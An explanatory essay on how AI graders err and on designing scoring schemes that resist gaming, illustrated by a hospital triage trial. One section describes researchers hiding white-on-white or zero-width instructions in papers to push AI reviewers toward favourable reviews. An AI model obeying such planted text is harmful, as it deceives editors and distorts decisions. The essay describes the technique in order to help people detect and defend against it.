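Self-preference is an AI grader's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing from elsewhere. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this is hard to measure, since a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate bias from quality by comparing a model's ratings of its own answers with ratings from three other models. It finds that both writing style and training data affect the bias. However, the three other models may also be biased.

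Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because they have definite right answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. A hospital that used a weak model as its judge could therefore mark a nurse down for following good advice.

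An AI grader doesn't always favour models from its own company. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the grader was, if anything, stricter with a model from the same company, though that comparison used only 14 items.

AI graders may also change their choice between two answers when the order changes, and they tend to prefer longer answers. Fuller notes, which may have raised clinicians' grades in the Kenyan study, could therefore sway an AI grader too. The hospital can test for this by comparing the AI's grades for a short and a long write-up of the same facts. The standard form it uses for blinding human assessors would also help.

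### Hidden instructions in submitted papers

Some researchers have tried to influence AI graders directly. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 research papers containing concealed instructions to any AI reviewer. Most asked for a favourable review, some asked the system to recommend acceptance, and three set out in detail what the review should say. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) explains that authors can hide such text by printing it in white on a white page or by using characters with no width. Human readers don't see the hidden text, but software that extracts the paper's text passes it to the model with everything else.

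Conferences have set rules for both authors and reviewers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, classes hidden instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 policy. CHI, a conference on how people use computers, cautions reviewers against using language models at all. Rules for reviewers are hard to enforce because neither people nor detection software can reliably identify AI-written reviews without also accusing many innocent reviewers. The 18 papers show that authors have tried hiding instructions, but not how often this happens or whether it changed any decision.

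A patient's file can carry the same risk if the AI adviser writes part of it. A standard sentence stating that the assessment followed all guidelines might be enough to raise a grade, even if it isn't hidden or meant to influence anyone. The hospital can give the grader only the facts needed for grading, then test it by adding such a sentence to some practice files and checking whether the grades change.

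### Errors the grader shares with the adviser

Removing style and hidden text from a file does not remove mistakes that the grader and the adviser both tend to make. Suppose a nurse makes 100 AI-assisted decisions, of which 80 are right. A grader that errs independently on 10% of cases passes 72 of the right decisions and 2 of the wrong ones, for a total of 74. A grader built on the same model as the adviser also passes 72 of the right decisions, but it tends to accept the same mistaken advice the nurse accepted, so it passes 12 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 84.

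The total of 84 is closer to the truth than 74, but it comes from a much worse grader. One in seven of the decisions it passes is wrong, compared with one in 37 for the independent grader.

The damage is greater when the hospital uses the second grader to test whether the AI's advice helps. Suppose nurses working without AI also get 80 of 100 decisions right but make different mistakes, and the grader misses only 2 of those 20. It passes 74 of their decisions and 84 of those made with AI, so the hospital sees a gain of 10 points when there is none. Even if the advice reduced the number of right decisions to 70, the grader, at the same rates as before, would pass 63 of those and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. The total of 81 would still look like an improvement over 74.

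Studies have found that different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% that random guessing would produce. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

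Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases where two specialised graders were most confident and wrong. Ordinary language models repeated one grader's wrong verdicts 96% of the time and the other's 86.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, they would have matched about half the time. A hospital that sent only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore miss many of the errors that AI systems share.

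On criteria with several possible grades, the AI graders also agreed more with one another than with the human grades. That is weaker evidence of error, because human graders disagree among themselves and may follow unwritten conventions.

### Why similar graders add little

A hospital with several AI graders could use the majority verdict. The table shows the average result for the same 100 decisions. The graders in the last row all miss the same 12 wrong decisions, but their mistakes about right decisions are independent.

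| Graders | Right decisions passed, of 80 | Wrong decisions passed, of 20 | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent grader | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Majority of three independent graders | 77.8 | 0.6 | 78.3 |
| One grader that shares the adviser's errors | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Majority of three that share the adviser's errors | 77.8 | 12 | 89.8 |

Combining the votes of three independent graders brings the result closer to the true figure of 80, but using three similar graders moves it further away, because the vote removes the unrelated mistakes that had partly offset the shared ones.

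Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much information a panel provides when its members' errors overlap. If n graders have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent graders. The researchers asked ten graders, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each, to choose the better of two answers. Their average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent graders. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth less than 1.8.

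Some overlap in errors is natural, because some cases are hard for everyone. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each case's difficulty for the small models, the correlation among leading models' errors barely changed on one dataset and fell only slightly on another. Choosing leading models from different companies didn't help much either, because they had about as many errors in common as models from the same company.

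Six leading large models together gave as much independent information as 1.9 independent graders, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. This figure doesn't predict accuracy. On the same test, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

Counting each vote as separate evidence can also make a chance difference look real. In one set of tests, 28% of comparisons were statistically significant when researchers counted every vote separately but not when they counted each case once.

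### Procedures from wargaming

Wargame organisers have to grade decisions that have no correct answer. Players describe what they want to do, and a referee decides whether it works. Over two centuries, organisers have developed procedures that range from fixed tables to the referee's free judgement.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), an October preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tests these procedures on AI referees. It uses 378 player actions from nine games. For each action, the player states the odds of success, the referee turns them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the result. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same and changed only how the referee set the target. The table shows how many results changed when the same AI system ruled on the same actions again.

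| How the referee sets the target | Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the rulebook's number within limits and gives a reason | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Chooses a number freely | 15.9% | 13.5% |

The share of results that changed was only about 3 percentage points higher when one AI system replaced the other than when the same system ran again, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. The procedure clearly affected consistency, so a hospital should choose one before comparing AI systems. It could calculate a provisional grade from the records and let the AI grader move it by at most one step, with a reason from the file.

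Making a score more consistent can also make it easier to game. The rulebook on its own always gives the same ruling, but it calculates the target from the player's stated odds and adds a bonus when the player lists more arguments for an action than against it. A player who understood the rule could raise the chance of success by overstating the odds and the arguments in favor. Epstein's players followed a fixed script, so the test doesn't show how much this would matter. The test also has no correct rulings to compare with, so it can't show which procedure is most accurate.

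A panel of four AI systems, each choosing freely, changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8. A hospital that checked only the overall pass rate could likewise miss large changes in individual nurses' scores.

The panel also gave no useful warning about doubtful cases. Its members never reported uncertainty in 1,511 rulings, and results were no more likely to change when the members disagreed widely.

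Epstein proposes that anyone who uses an AI grader publish an "adjudication statement" listing the system and its settings, how far it may depart from the written criteria, how often it changes its own rulings, and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One finding from the games rested on just 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time an AI referee ruled again.

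### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its AI system, Claude, carries out. The scale runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for fully autonomous work. At level 4, "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic put 26% of the work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February. It put none at level 5.

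IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents. Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude system assigned the levels. Using a separate system doesn't make the rating independent, because the two systems may share a mistaken idea of what it means to lead a task.

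Anthropic disclosed this arrangement and acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, but the disclosure doesn't show how far off the figure might be. A constant bias would not easily explain the rise, since a rater that wrongly put 10% of tasks at level 4 would have produced a figure of about 10% in February too. But the bias may have changed over time, because as Claude did more of the work, more tasks would have come close to the line between collaborating and leading, where mistakes are most likely.

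People could measure this error by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its internal risk teams' and have them monitor such figures.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of outside assessment. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see, although they no longer have to rely on Claude's ratings.

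Automatic records are a better check where they exist. In a study of its programming tool, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify work sessions and compared the results with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model classed as creating or changing code. Logs like these could not be used to determine who led a piece of research.

### Correcting for a grader's known errors

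A hospital can defend using an AI grader if the grader comes from a different source than the adviser, people have graded a random sample of the same decisions, and the hospital corrects the results for the errors found in that sample. Using a different source makes shared errors less likely, but the hospital needs the human grades to see how many remain.

The sample has to be random because error rates vary with the type of case. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the same grader was wrong on 2% of items from a film catalogue and 22% of items from Amazon. That study's human graders could see the AI's verdict on their forms, which may have influenced them. A hospital's reviewers should grade each case before seeing the AI's verdict. The reviewers will make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains how these carry over into the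 correction.

Let θ be the true share of right decisions and p the share that the AI grader passes. Let q₁ be the share of right decisions it passes, and q₀ the share of wrong decisions it fails. The grader passes some right decisions and some wrong ones, so

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI graders. The grader that shared the adviser's errors passed 84% of decisions, including 90% of the right ones, and failed 40% of the wrong ones. The corrected figure is

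(0.84 + 0.4 − 1) / (0.4 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8

which is the true share.

The formula needs enough human grades of both right and wrong cases. The recommender study had only three examples of one kind for its film catalogue, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero. The formula also fails when a grader finds nothing wrong. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI grader reported no defects in the work of AI agents that handle transactions, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

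Even with a larger sample, the correction can be imprecise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, and describes an alternative called PPI++. PPI++ starts with the share of sampled decisions that people passed, then adjusts it if the AI grader passed a larger or smaller share of the sample than of the other decisions. The table gives approximate margins of error when people grade 200 decisions and the AI grades another 5,000.

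| AI grader | Human sample alone | Correction formula | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | ±5.5 points | ±5.4 points | ±3.9 points |
| Shares the adviser's errors | ±5.5 points | ±16 points | ±5.3 points |

If the grader shares the adviser's errors, the hospital would do better to ignore the 5,000 AI grades than to use the formula, and PPI++ barely improves on the human sample alone. The independent grader is worth having only if the hospital combines its grades with the human ones efficiently.

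The formula is more useful when one human-graded sample can serve many groups, such as 50 wards. This requires the grader to have the same error rates in every group. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made this assumption when it used an AI system to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The paper measured the system's error rates on pairs that included AI reviews, then applied them to pairs written entirely by people. It calls the assumption plausible but untested.

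The assumption is least safe when a hospital compares decisions made with and without AI advice. Suppose it measures the error rates only on unaided decisions, where the grader passes 90% of the right ones and fails 90% of the wrong ones. If it applies those rates to the AI-assisted decisions, the corrected figure is

(0.84 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.925

The true figure is still 80%, so the correction increases the error from 4 points to 12.5. The hospital therefore needs a separate human-graded sample for each side of the comparison.

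## Putting a scoring scheme together and keeping it reliable

Human-graded samples cost money, so a hospital should decide what it wants to know before paying for any. Suppose a hospital has ten intake nurses who each see 1,000 patients a month, and it wants to know whether its AI tool helps them decide whom to admit. The figures below are invented, but they show how each choice limits the next.

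### The outcome and the ways to game it

The hospital can't observe the whole outcome, but it can count serious harm. It counts a patient as seriously harmed if, within 30 days of registering, they die, go into intensive care, or suffer a serious infection or fall in hospital. In an ordinary month this happens to about 2% of patients.

Before adopting any measure, the hospital asks a few experienced nurses how they would improve the number without helping anyone. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, calls this "pre-gaming". He warns against making a new work rule to block every trick, because detailed rules stop good staff from using their judgement. The hospital instead uses the nurses' answers to decide what each measure is for.

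| Candidate measure | An easy way to game it | Its use in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm among everyone who registers | Admit almost everyone | Main measure |
| Admissions per 1,000 patients | Send sick people home | Reported beside the main measure |
| Returns within seven days, from the hospital's own files | Relabel returns as planned reviews | Tracked, but not used to judge the tool |
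| Reviewers' grades of the nurses' notes | Write longer notes | Feedback only |
| Agreement with the AI | Accept its advice unread | None |

The first two measures work as a pair, since the easiest way to game either one makes the other look worse.

### The record, the period and the missing patients

The hospital gets its data on deaths and later hospital stays from the regional register, whose clerks don't know which patients had AI advice. It uses the register as it stands 60 days after each visit. This cutoff leaves time for late entries but prevents anyone from correcting the data until they like the result.

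Some patients will be missing from the register because they live outside the region or gave a wrong name. Even a small share can matter when the harm is rare. Suppose the trial has 20,000 patients in each group, and harm falls from 2.0% to 1.6% with the tool, which is 80 fewer cases (320 instead of 400). If 2% of patients are missing from the register, that is 400 in each group, five times the difference the hospital hopes to detect.

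The hospital therefore plans to look for missing patients through the national death register and their family doctors. It will count any it still can't find in their original group and report how many are missing from each group. It will also recalculate the result under less favourable assumptions, such as that missing patients who had AI advice were harmed at twice the usual rate.

### The comparison group and its size

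Software shows the nurse the AI's advice for a random half of patients, chosen after they register. The hospital accepts some risk of contamination because ten nurses are too few to divide into two comparable groups. Counting everyone who registers avoids selective labels.

Let p₁ be the rate of harm without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

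7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The number rises steeply as the expected benefit shrinks:

| Harm with the tool, against 2.0% without it | Patients needed per group | Time for ten nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | Two weeks |
| 1.6% | 17,300 | Three and a half months |
| 1.8% | 73,100 | Fifteen months |

Few tools halve serious harm, and the hospital does not want to wait fifteen months. It plans for a drop to 1.6% and runs the trial for four months, which gives 20,000 patients per group and some allowance for missing records. The plausible range will extend about 2.6 cases per 1,000 on either side of the estimate.

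The hospital writes down in advance that it will keep the tool if every value in that range is a reduction in harm and admissions rise by no more than 10 per 1,000. It must also decide what to do if the result is unclear, since a tool that prevents 2 cases per 1,000 would probably fail this test. The hospital might extend the trial if the tool is cheap and abandon it if expensive.

### Back-checks and what they cost

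To check the register, reviewers from another hospital assess a sample of the full patient files without seeing the register's entries. A simple random sample would consist almost entirely of patients who were fine, so the sample includes a larger share of the files where mistakes are likely.

| What the register shows | Patients | Share checked | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 800 | 1 in 4 | 200 |
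| A return visit without serious harm | 2,000 | 1 in 5 | 400 |
| Neither | 37,200 | 1 in 100 | 372 |

To estimate the total number of errors, the hospital multiplies each error by the number of patients its file represents, so an error in the last row counts as 100. At £30 a file, the checks cost about £29,000, or 73p per patient in the trial. That is reasonable for a decision about a tool that will affect 120,000 patients a year, but would be too much for choosing a new form. Manheim similarly advises matching the effort spent on a measure to its importance and the likelihood of manipulation.

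Spending more would not make the record perfect. If the register missed serious harm in one in 500 of the patients in the last row, it would miss 74 cases, nearly as many as the difference the trial is designed to detect. Yet a sample of 372 files would include none of those cases almost half the time. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the total count of harm, because clerks who don't know which patients had advice should miss about the same share of harm in each group.

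### Who sees the scores and what depends on them

The trial decides only whether the hospital keeps the tool. It does not affect any nurse's pay, because serious harm is too rare to judge one person by. A nurse with 1,000 patients would expect about 20 cases a month, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 11 to 29. A nurse who prevented a fifth of them would average 16, well within that range.

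The results also arrive too late to help a nurse learn. Manheim notes that delayed rewards may motivate people less than immediate feedback. The hospital therefore keeps teaching separate from scoring, and each week sends every nurse a few of their own cases with what happened next and no score. These include some admitted patients who went home the next morning without treatment. If nurses saw only the patients who returned seriously ill, they would learn to admit more people, because a needless admission is rarely noticed.

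Following patients for 30 days requires linking private records. The register's staff link them and replace names with random codes before the analysts see anything. Nurses see their own cases, while managers see only the combined results for all ten nurses. Combined results could hide a dangerous nurse, so a reviewer who finds unsafe care reports it through the hospital's ordinary safety procedure.

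### Giving less weight to data that people can game

Suppose the hospital keeps the tool and a year later decides to pay nurses a bonus for a low seven-day return rate, because returns are common enough to count every quarter. Some nurses will be better than others at lowering the rate by relabelling. The hospital then has to decide how much weight to give the return rate.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this choice. As in the earlier example based on *Muddled Information*, each nurse adds β times their gaming ability to their natural score. Here the natural score stands for quality, and β is the weight the hospital puts on the final score. After the hospital corrects for average inflation, its average squared error in judging quality is

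(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first part is the cost of ignoring real differences between nurses, and the second is the cost of mistaking gaming for quality.

| How the hospital chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses data from before the bonus | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Allows in advance for how nurses will respond | 0.59 | 0.29 |

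A hospital that trusts its old data does no better here than one that ignores the score. Refitting brings most of the benefit, and lowering the weight further reduces the error by another 9%. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 loses little information but makes gaming less worthwhile, so the scores become more informative.

The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once nurses are gaming less, a new analysis will produce a weight of 0.74, and an analyst could reasonably complain that the hospital is underusing good data. If the hospital then raised the weight to 0.74, the gaming would return.

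The model assumes that the hospital wants only to judge quality accurately and that extra effort to raise the score does nothing for patients. If the bonus also leads nurses to examine patients more carefully, a lower weight would lose some of that benefit. The best weight can be above 1 if the best gamers tend to be the worst nurses, because mild gaming then makes good and bad nurses look more alike than they are.

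### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test a rule designed to anticipate gaming. Many Kenyan lenders decide how much to lend a person based on how they use their phone. The researchers built an app that recorded similar data and paid people according to what it predicted about them.

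The experiment had three stages. At first, participants' phone use did not affect their pay, so the app recorded their normal habits. The researchers then paid people to change a single habit, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to learn how easily each habit could be changed. Finally, they offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that a person had a particular characteristic, such as a high income.

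People could change some habits much more easily than others. The number of texts they sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Someone near the top of the range for gaming ability also found changing habits about twice as easy as someone near the bottom.

The standard rule for income added about 0.6 shillings for each call a person made and deducted 0.4 for each text they sent. The rule designed to account for gaming kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.1, because people could easily send fewer. The researchers randomly varied which rule people faced and whether they saw its formula. The table gives the typical error in payments across all the characteristics.

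| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Anticipates gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula increased the error by 23%. When people were shown the new formula, the error was only 9% higher than with the standard one hidden. This is good evidence that allowing for gaming in advance can reduce the error that comes from disclosing a formula. But the average payment was only about $4, so even the new formula's typical error was about as large as the payment. Adjusting for gaming can't turn a weak measure into a good one, and phone habits explained less than 3% of the differences in income.

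Each challenge also lasted just a week, so people had little time to discover hidden rules or better tricks. For income alone, the new rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

A hospital might not want to pay nurses to relabel returns to learn how easily they can do it. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) instead estimate the difficulty of changing each habit from hypothetical survey questions. According to their model, this would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement for income but none for intelligence. Asking nurses how easily they could change each measure is therefore worth trying, but it isn't a reliable substitute for testing.

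### Held-out measures

A held-out measure is one that the hospital tracks but doesn't reward. If a bonus improves care, the held-out measure should usually improve along with the rewarded one. Suppose that in the two years before the bonus, whenever the seven-day return rate fell by one point, emergency visits to any hospital within 30 days fell by about 0.8 points. The hospital rewards a lower return rate, which it calculates from its own files, and uses emergency visits, taken from the register, as the held-out measure.

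| Among patients sent home | Before the bonus | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Returns within seven days (rewarded) | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Emergency visits within 30 days (held out) | 9.0% | 8.8% |

If the old relationship had held, a 1.2-point drop in returns would have reduced emergency visits to about 8.0%. With 21,000 patients sent home each quarter, chance would seldom move that rate by more than 0.4 points, so the gap needs explaining.

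Gaming is only one possible explanation. Nurses might have begun telephoning patients after two days, which could prevent early returns without affecting later ones. A hard winter might have raised emergency visits everywhere, or the register might have begun to include private clinics. The hospital can check the same rates at another hospital that has no bonus, which would show the effect of the winter or the clinics. It can also calculate the seven-day return rate from the register. If that rate is still close to 5%, nurses may be relabelling returns or patients may be going elsewhere, and back-checks can show which.

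Two measures that move together can both be wrong. For example, needless admissions may lower both rates. A held-out measure should therefore have a different weakness from the rewarded one. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where adding tests in more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat on all of them.

Brian Jacob, one of the economists who had studied cheating in Chicago's schools, found that scores on the city's test rose sharply after the city began holding schools and pupils to account for them. Younger pupils did not improve on a low-stakes state test. His analysis of individual questions suggested that pupils had learned skills specific to the city's test and had tried harder on it. Extra effort on a test that counts is not cheating, but it would make the two sets of scores diverge as cheating would.

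In 2008 the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke turned the idea into a formal test of whether a measure becomes a poorer guide to the true goal once an organisation starts to reward it. They found signs of this in an American job-training programme. The test requires records of both the measure and the goal from before the reward began, so the hospital should start collecting its held-out measure early. The hospital should also avoid reacting to every small change in that measure, or nurses will soon treat it as another target.

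### Uncertain weights and fair notice

Another defence is to tell people what might count but not how much. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this in 2018, in a model where a worker has two tasks and only the worker knows which is easier.

Suppose a nurse has ten spare hours a month for either examining patients more carefully or explaining to them when to come back. An hour spent on examinations earns £60 if the hospital pays only for the examination score, and an hour spent on explanations earns £50 if it pays only for the explanation score. If the hospital announces that each score counts for half, those rates fall to £30 and £25. The nurse then earns £300 by spending all ten hours on examinations and £275 by dividing them equally, and so neglects explanations.

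If the hospital instead tosses a coin at the end of the month to choose which one score to pay for, ten hours of examinations earn either £600 or nothing. Dividing the time earns either £300 or £250. The averages are still £300 and £275, so a nurse who doesn't mind risk will still spend all ten hours on examinations, but one who dislikes risk may now divide the time.

Ederer and colleagues find that such uncertainty is most useful when the employer needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one. It also makes pay riskier, so the hospital may have to pay more on average to keep its nurses. It does not protect against a trick that raises both scores.

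The coin toss still gives nurses some notice, because they know both measures and the odds. Keeping the measures secret gives them no notice and makes mistakes harder to challenge. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, objects even to random rules, on the grounds that people should know how an organisation judges them. European data protection law also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

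Some evidence supports keeping a scoring formula secret. Björkegren and colleagues report that local officials in Colombia learned the formula that decided who could receive a welfare programme, and that the resulting manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. In the Kenyan experiment, people who had not seen the formula changed their habits in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

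But secret rules can suddenly stop working if someone figures them out. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's hidden rules, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A reasonable compromise is to publish the measures, the method and the appeals process for nurses, and to keep secret only which files the reviewers will check.

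### Revising the measures

People learn to game a measure over time, so the hospital has to keep checking it. Courty and Marschke describe how this happened in the job-training programme, which rewarded local agencies for the share of trainees who had a job when they left. The agencies had some choice over the leaving date, so they promptly recorded trainees with jobs as having left and kept others formally enrolled for as long as the rules allowed, in case they found work. Officials later checked employment about three months after trainees left, which made it harder for agencies to benefit from choosing the date.

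Revising a scoring rule can also make it worse. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a decision-maker refits a rule each time people respond to the last one. The first rule relies on a habit that is easy to fake, and its average squared error rises from 0.25 to about 4,200 once people respond. The next rule gives that habit almost no weight and has an error of about 1,500. People then stop faking the habit, so it looks informative again and the third rule relies on it once more. The process never settles. A rule designed to allow for people's responses from the start has an error of about 7. The researchers chose an extreme case to make the problem clear, but a hospital would make the same mistake if it reinstated an old measure because it had started to look reliable.

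Frequent inspections on a predictable schedule can teach people how to evade them. Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mobarak found this among vendors in Chile, where selling one kind of fish was banned for part of the year. A hospital should therefore vary which wards it checks and on which days.

The hospital can reduce these risks by reviewing its measures on a fixed date each year, using the held-out measure, the back-checks and a new round of pre-gaming. The company that halved its quota for AI queries did so without looking at what employees had been asking. When the hospital replaces a measure, it can run the old and new ones together for a quarter, so that a change in definition doesn't look like a change in care. It should give nurses notice of new rules and never apply them to work already done.

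### Weak incentives and expert judgement

The simplest way to reduce gaming is to make less depend on the number. Manheim suggests using measures to set a minimum standard or a limited reward, not as targets to maximise, and dropping a measure when gaming does more harm than the incentive does good. A minimum standard may cause some bunching, but nurses who already care about their patients, for example, may need little or no bonus to exceed it.

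Expert judgement can consider what a score leaves out. A senior nurse who reads 20 of a colleague's cases may notice that one difficult night produced most of the bad results, or that a good return rate came from sending every frail patient to someone else. But experts have favourites, and staff can spend their time impressing them. The hospital can limit this by asking two reviewers from elsewhere to judge the cases separately, with the colleague's name removed, and to give their reasons.

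The better choice depends partly on size. A clinic with a single intake nurse would need almost three years to detect a fall in serious harm from 2.0% to 1.6%, and by then the tool would probably have changed several times. The clinic would learn more by joining a trial with other clinics and having an outside expert review the nurse's cases in the meantime.
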